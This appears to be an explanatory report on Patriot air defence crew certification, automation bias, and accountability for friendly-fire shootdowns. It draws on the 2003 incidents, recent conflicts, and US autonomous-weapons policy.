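Failing certification mainly affects the unit. To count as ready, a battery needs at least two certified crews for its control van, and round-the-clock operations in eight-hour shifts could require a third, according to Graves and colleagues. One failed crew can therefore leave a battery unready until that crew passes or another replaces it. The crew normally practises and tries again, often on nearly the same battle, which makes the second attempt a weak test of judgment.

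Personnel shortages can also distort certification results. In 2014, a platoon sergeant in 4-3 ADA told the Army that a "severe lack of personnel" had been one of the unit's greatest obstacles and had put leaders and soldiers in places they wouldn't normally be. The soldiers benefited from learning each other's jobs, but a pass earned with stand-ins is weaker evidence of how the crew that later goes to war will perform.

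### Friendly aircraft and false tracks

No public description of Table VIII includes a requirement for crews to face a friendly aircraft labeled hostile, an ambiguous track or a software error. 5-7 ADA's list did not include one either. The omission is odd because Graves and colleagues list protecting friendly aircraft first among a tactical control officer's duties.

Crews may still meet such tracks even though public descriptions don't mention them. The SPEAR battles used the real mix of enemy, allied and American aircraft in the region where the unit was going. Some included broken communications or degraded equipment, and the simulator operators could add a surprise at short notice when an observer wanted to make a point. An evaluator could therefore have shown a crew a misclassified jet, but nothing the Army has published establishes whether every crew must handle one to pass.

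A likely reason the Army has published no such standard is that experienced Patriot soldiers disagree about ambiguous cases. Graves and colleagues found no accepted set of good practices for making decisions. To grade a decision to hold fire, the Army would first have to settle what a good one is, at least for its test scenarios.

Stricter rules of engagement have also given crews fewer chances to practise making decisions. For some missions the Army adds rules that specify exactly who must give permission in each situation. Commanders understandably want these rules after 2003 because they protect friendly aircraft. But Graves and colleagues noticed that they replaced potential decisions with a procedure in which the crew asked for approval and did as headquarters directed. Such a crew would be in a difficult position if it lost its radio link and had to decide alone.

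The public standards do mention fratricide for officers higher up. Air defence artillery fire control officers represent the Army's missile units in the centres from which the Air Force controls the airspace. According to Aronson's *Eyes on the skies*, they certified against a simulated air attack in an exercise called Spartan Shield 25-2, and the aims included coordinating shots in time, not firing too many missiles at one target, and preventing fratricide. An Army evaluator told Aronson that it was the only time these officers trained with the control centres outside real operations.

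Aronson calls the standard these officers had to reach an "Air Battle Management Level". The name suggests that the Army grades them separately on air battle management, much as it graded simulated battles by aim level. Separate grading would be a useful model for crews, since it distinguishes fighting the air battle from a battery's other work.

The Fires Center of Excellence's *Patriot TOP GUN Individual Student Assessment Plan* (2022) also requires students on the Top Gun course to take a closed-book exam on Patriot's capabilities and limits. Its 13 topics include software limitations, friend-or-foe operations and the logic by which the system classifies anti-radiation missiles, which caused the Tornado to appear as a missile on the crew's display. An earlier exam covers how the radar starts and evaluates tracks, with case studies.

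The Army teaches how the software can go wrong, but the exam questions are multiple choice and true or false, and most of the people answering them outrank the lieutenants and assistants who sit at the consoles. The exam also can't test whether an operator would use this knowledge during a countdown.

### What a networked command system changes

The Army is replacing Patriot's control vans with its new Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS), which links different radars and launchers into one fire-control network. In a branch publication on DVIDS, the Army describes IBCS as "the direct replacement" for the command posts of Patriot, THAAD and the brigades above them. Poland has already declared its IBCS-enabled Patriot system fully operational, according to the U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system*.

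Without IBCS, a crew sees its own battery's radar picture and whatever the battalion sends. With IBCS, operators see a picture built from several kinds of sensor, and the weapons they control can be away from the radar that found the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this wider air picture, which a battery on a working network has by default.

The F/A-18 case is less encouraging, because similar radars may have made the same mistake there. A network that merges reports from several radars into a single track could make such false agreement more convincing, because the operator would see one track instead of three separate reports. A different type of radar on the network, not subject to the same interference, could expose the error. The operator therefore needs to know which sensors a track depends on, which is a new subject for training. The software also has to match the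 reports correctly. In the 2006 test of Patriot software, wrongly matched tracks were among the problems that accompanied simulated fratricides.

Certification will have to change, if only because IBCS replaces the console that Table II covered in 5-7 ADA's programme. The crew tables are written for three people from one battery working in a van, which may no longer describe the people who fire. The Army has not explained publicly how it will rewrite the tables for IBCS, or whether soldiers who certified on the old vans will have to start again.

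Other changes affect who will take the tests. The Army was due to merge its specialties for Patriot fire control operators and launcher crews into a single job, 14W, on 1 October 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026). The new specialty also includes soldiers who operate THAAD. The Army hoped to recruit about 300 soldiers before the change took effect, according to Terrill's *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026).

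A single specialty gives commanders more people to choose from when filling an empty seat, which would have helped 4-3 ADA in 2014. It also takes the Army further from the Israeli model, in which operators trained only for the air battle. A soldier who must learn launchers, consoles and possibly a second missile system will have less time for each, unless the Army lengthens the training or lets soldiers specialise after they reach a unit.

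The Army has also tried to make the console easier to learn. Soldiers testing Patriot upgrades in 2022 used a friendlier interface meant to speed up training (Dale, 2022, *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades*). If operators master the switches sooner, instructors could spend the time saved on confusing tracks. They could instead send people to their units earlier, although Hawley's team had found that better controls increased the need for training.

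### The Ukrainian crews' short course

In January 2023, Ukrainian soldiers began learning to operate Patriot at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, where the US Army has its air defence school. Murphy (2023) reported in *Ukrainian soldiers near finish of Patriot missile training in Oklahoma* that by 21 March they had almost finished and would soon go home with a battery. The course therefore took less than three months, compared with the American minimum of eight or nine months, which Hawley and colleagues already considered far too short.

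The comparison is not quite fair to either side. The American figures include months in a unit after school, while the Ukrainians had to learn that part in a war. Ukraine had also been defending itself against Russian aircraft and missiles for almost a year, so it could send people who already understood air defence and mainly needed to learn a new system, whereas an American recruit has to learn both.

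The early results of Ukraine's Patriot crews looked good. In May 2023 Ukraine's air force announced that a Patriot battery had shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, and the Pentagon confirmed it. But Ukraine was also operating Patriot equipment from European countries, with crews who had trained in Europe, so it's hard to credit any one interception to the Fort Sill course. Intercepting a Kinzhal also requires speed and a correct sequence of actions, the part of the job that a short course can teach best.

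Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot during a Russian missile and drone attack in August 2024. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said that a Patriot battery had shot the aircraft down because units were badly coordinated. The air force did not confirm this. If she was right, conditions resembled those of 2003, with friendly jets in the same sky as the missiles crews were trying to stop. But poor coordination between units would point to a failure above the level of the crew.

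### Patriot crews in the Middle East

On 23 June 2025, Patriot crews defending Al Udeid air base in Qatar against an Iranian missile attack fired the largest salvo of Patriot missiles up to then, according to TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. The Army's drills prepare crews for this kind of attack, so it provides little evidence of how the same soldiers would handle an ambiguous radar track among returning aircraft.

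Far more fighting followed in 2026. Army air defenders are in the largest air and missile defence fight in American history, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*. The force was already strained in 2025, when General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, said that only 14 of its 15 Patriot battalions were available and that one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days.

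A deployment of that length outlasts a yearly certification, so the crews would have to retake Table VIII while guarding a real site or let their certification lapse. They would gain experience that no simulator offers, including long watches that are hard to reproduce at home. But months of seeing mostly correct symbols could also encourage automation bias.

The Army plans to add three battalions, one a year from the 2029 to the 2031 budget years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System*. With four batteries per battalion and two certified crews per battery, they will need at least 24 more crews, or 72 people. With three crews per battery, they will need 36 crews, or 108 people. These are small numbers for an army, so finding enough people should be less difficult than finding experienced ones. The new battalions will need trainers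 and evaluators from the existing ones, and the Army's test of PDB-7 showed how losing its best operators to other units affects a unit.

Friendly fire has occurred again in this war, but the known American losses do not involve a US Patriot crew. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. Press reports attribute the loss to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed this when Air Data News published *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", as Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

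In December 2024 the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Navy investigators named insufficient joint training as a contributing factor, along with weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the ships and units involved, according to Abraham's *Iran war*. The Gettysburg is an Aegis ship, and the Army's critics had wanted Patriot crews to copy the Navy's checking habits. Those habits evidently don't protect friendly aircraft by themselves when units have had too little practice working together, so it also matters that the Army's fire control officers rarely train with the Air Force centres they depend on.

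## Who is responsible when a crew does as it was trained

After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted the director for not terminating the engagement after the missiles launched, although there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had acted as the Army had trained them to act, in a command climate that reinforced the training.

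### The recommended reprimand

By the Navy's account of the missiles' flight, the director had less than 10 seconds to see that the track was wrong, decide to abort and get the order to the battery. The board had much longer to study the same evidence, and it knew that an American pilot had died. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it.

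Hawley's charge is plausible but hard to check, because he does not describe the evidence and the board's report is classified. A track moving at the speed of a jet would have been a much stronger clue than a brief flicker on one display.

A stronger criticism of the director might be that an officer who gives orders about launchers should know when the batteries are in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know or forgot. But the practice of keeping launchers on standby, which turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, was less than two weeks old.

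The reprimand was probably never issued. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The findings had taken more than 20 months to appear because General John Abizaid, who led the command, had asked for a review of them. Frushour did not know the outcome of that review. The Post's article does not mention the board's recommendation, and Hawley does not say what became of it. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told the newspaper that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

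The finding that soldiers broke launch procedures, which NBC News Clone reported, counts against Hawley's defence of the crews. If it is right, some soldiers did not do exactly what the Army taught them, though they may have followed habits that their units taught in place of the written procedure.

The military did punish an F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, for a friendly-fire bombing a year earlier, in April 2002, that killed four Canadian soldiers and seriously injured eight. A general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. The general said he did so because Schmidt had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order". Nobody has publicly accused the Patriot director of defying an order.

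### Positive human control

Hawley writes that for about 20 years systems like Patriot had been legally required to have "positive human control", a term nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used air defence systems. Developers and commanders would confidently say they had met it even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

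The law he cites is narrower than this suggests. In the late 1980s Congress barred federal agencies from supporting certain missile defences that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The ban covered strategic defences that attack a missile early in its flight, whereas Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles as they come down. If the ban had covered Patriot, automatic mode would have been hard to reconcile with its wording, because that mode fires even if nobody makes a decision.

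Hawley says one of the hard lessons of his career is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a crew stops a share *c* of the wrong shots and loses a share *d* of the right ones by checking. If the crew approves everything, *c* and *d* are both zero, and the battery behaves as it would with no crew. If the crew refuses one shot in ten at random, both are 10 per cent, so it fires less often but is no better at telling friend from enemy. Human judgment adds something only if *c* is larger than *d*.

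Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, calls the same problem "the illusion of human judgment," and Breaking Defense applies the phrase to Patriot in 2003. However, Hawley's claim does not describe every crew in that war. If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha and Echo batteries refused to fire on false tracks that the software had accepted.

In April 2026 the policy group ARI used the F/A-18 case to argue that human supervisors can end up approving whatever the machine proposes. It wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. It cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and that the picture keeps improving until about seven.

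This rule would probably have done little for Patriot. ARI would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay, which could include a battery facing ballistic missiles. Patriot already let units guarantee up to 30 seconds before an automatic launch, and if the RAF board's estimate is right, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training, a suitable display and commanders who expect operators to question the machine.

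### Can anyone be adequately trained?

By 2017 Hawley was "no longer sure" what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. He said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. People are poor at staying alert when little happens and at keeping track of what they need to know to intervene well. Simulators only partly help, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs skill are the hardest to simulate.

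He borrowed the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from Donald Norman to describe systems that still need people at critical moments but leave them badly placed to help. He also counted the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures made inevitable by how a system's parts interact. If that is right, a commander who certifies that a crew can supervise Patriot reliably is promising something no crew can deliver.

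Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they think automation bias is tractable and that well-matched technical and human safeguards offer the best chance of reducing the risk. Weapon Safe, which requires the crew's consent before a launch, is one such safeguard.

Hawley also continued to recommend better training. In the same 2017 paper, he called for crews who accept that the system can fail, practice on "tough cases", and a weapons development process that lets designers learn from users before they fix the design.

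His doubt and his advice are compatible if training can reduce mistakes without making supervision reliable. For training alone to have cut the share of mistaken engagements in 2003 to 1 per cent, crews would have had to stop about 21 of every 22 wrong shots while still engaging every real missile. Training that stopped half of the wrong shots would have fallen far short of this, but on average it would have spared one aircraft. An army that could have halved the risk and did not try is open to criticism even if it could never have eliminated it.

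### What the policies require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them, but does not define "appropriate". The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

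Under the directive's definitions, Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that protect occupied installations or crewed platforms from urgent or massed attacks. A battery defending a port from ballistic missiles fits that exemption well, but the batteries near Karbala were covering an advancing division, which is harder to call the "static defense" of an installation. The exemption does not remove the duties on training.

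The other policy is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed. It is not legally binding, but it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Its definition of AI is probably broad enough to cover software that classifies radar tracks.

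| Policy | What it asks for | Would passing Table VIII be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on certification | The armed services certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment | Probably, on paper |
| Directive 3000.09, on understanding | Training ensures that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions | Not by itself, going by the published tasks |
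| Political declaration | Training helps people make sound judgments and reduces automation bias | Only if crews also learn to question wrong symbols |

The Army can easily meet the certification duty on paper because it concerns the training that operators have received, and the Army has a gunnery programme that ends with a test. The duty to ensure that operators and commanders understand the system's limits is harder to meet. The task list of 5-7 ADA includes knowledge of the system but no misclassified track, so a crew could pass without showing that it knew how the software fails. The crew tables do not test battalion commanders, and the task list does not cover the battalion's van, where the tactical director works.

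Neither policy requires a test in which the machine is wrong and the crew has to notice. The Army could meet both by teaching the software's limits in a separate course, as it does in Top Gun, without changing Table VIII.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and separately for a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, but it does not set a standard for weapon crews. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

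Written policy is also weak evidence of practice. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects in the report included tools for recognising targets.

### The operator, the commander and the Army

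The argument for holding operators responsible is that they are the last people who can stop a wrong shot. The directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, describes this duty as carried over from the earlier version. If crews could always answer that they had followed their training, they would have less reason to question it.

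However, Elish (2016) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the accidents Elish (2019) studied, blame shifted from the automation and the people who controlled it indirectly to operators with limited knowledge and power to act.

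The recommended reprimand fits this pattern, as do the early reports that blamed the Tornado's dead crew, but the final outcome fits less well. Central Command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18 and found no negligence in the Tornado case, while several inquiries identified faults in software, training and communications. The operators were not punished, and no designer or senior commander is publicly known to have been punished either.

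Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a competent colleague with the same training and information would have made the same mistake. Operators at two batteries and the battalion all believed the missile near Karbala was real, so this part of the error was probably not personal. The test is harder to apply to the order to ready the launchers, because nobody has reported how many other directors would have remembered the mode.

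Under American military law, a service member who fails in a duty through negligence can be guilty of dereliction, but one who fails through ineptitude is not. An officer whom the Army had never taught to supervise the automation would therefore have a defence, and the question would be whether whoever judged that officer ready was responsible.

The unit's commander is often responsible. Commanders choose evaluators and scenarios, and a commander who knew about false tracks could have included some in the practice battles. But commanders certified crews against the Army's standard, with the soldiers and training time the Army gave them. One battalion commander in Kuwait pressed Raytheon about the false missiles, but crews still had no way to practise against them.

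The people who set the standard had the most knowledge and the most power to change it. Army tests had shown for years that the software misclassified tracks, but the Army neither taught crews about this nor required them to practise for it. *Machine Failing* (2024) extends the argument to how the military buys software. If operators can give feedback only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and accidents become more likely.

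This is the most convincing of the three positions for the misidentifications, though less so for the director's order. But it spreads responsibility over many officials and two decades, so nobody in particular has to answer. The directive partly solves this by assigning the duty to certify operators' training to the heads of the military services. For Patriot that is the Secretary of the Army, although the evaluators who decide whether a crew passes may come from the crew's own battalion.
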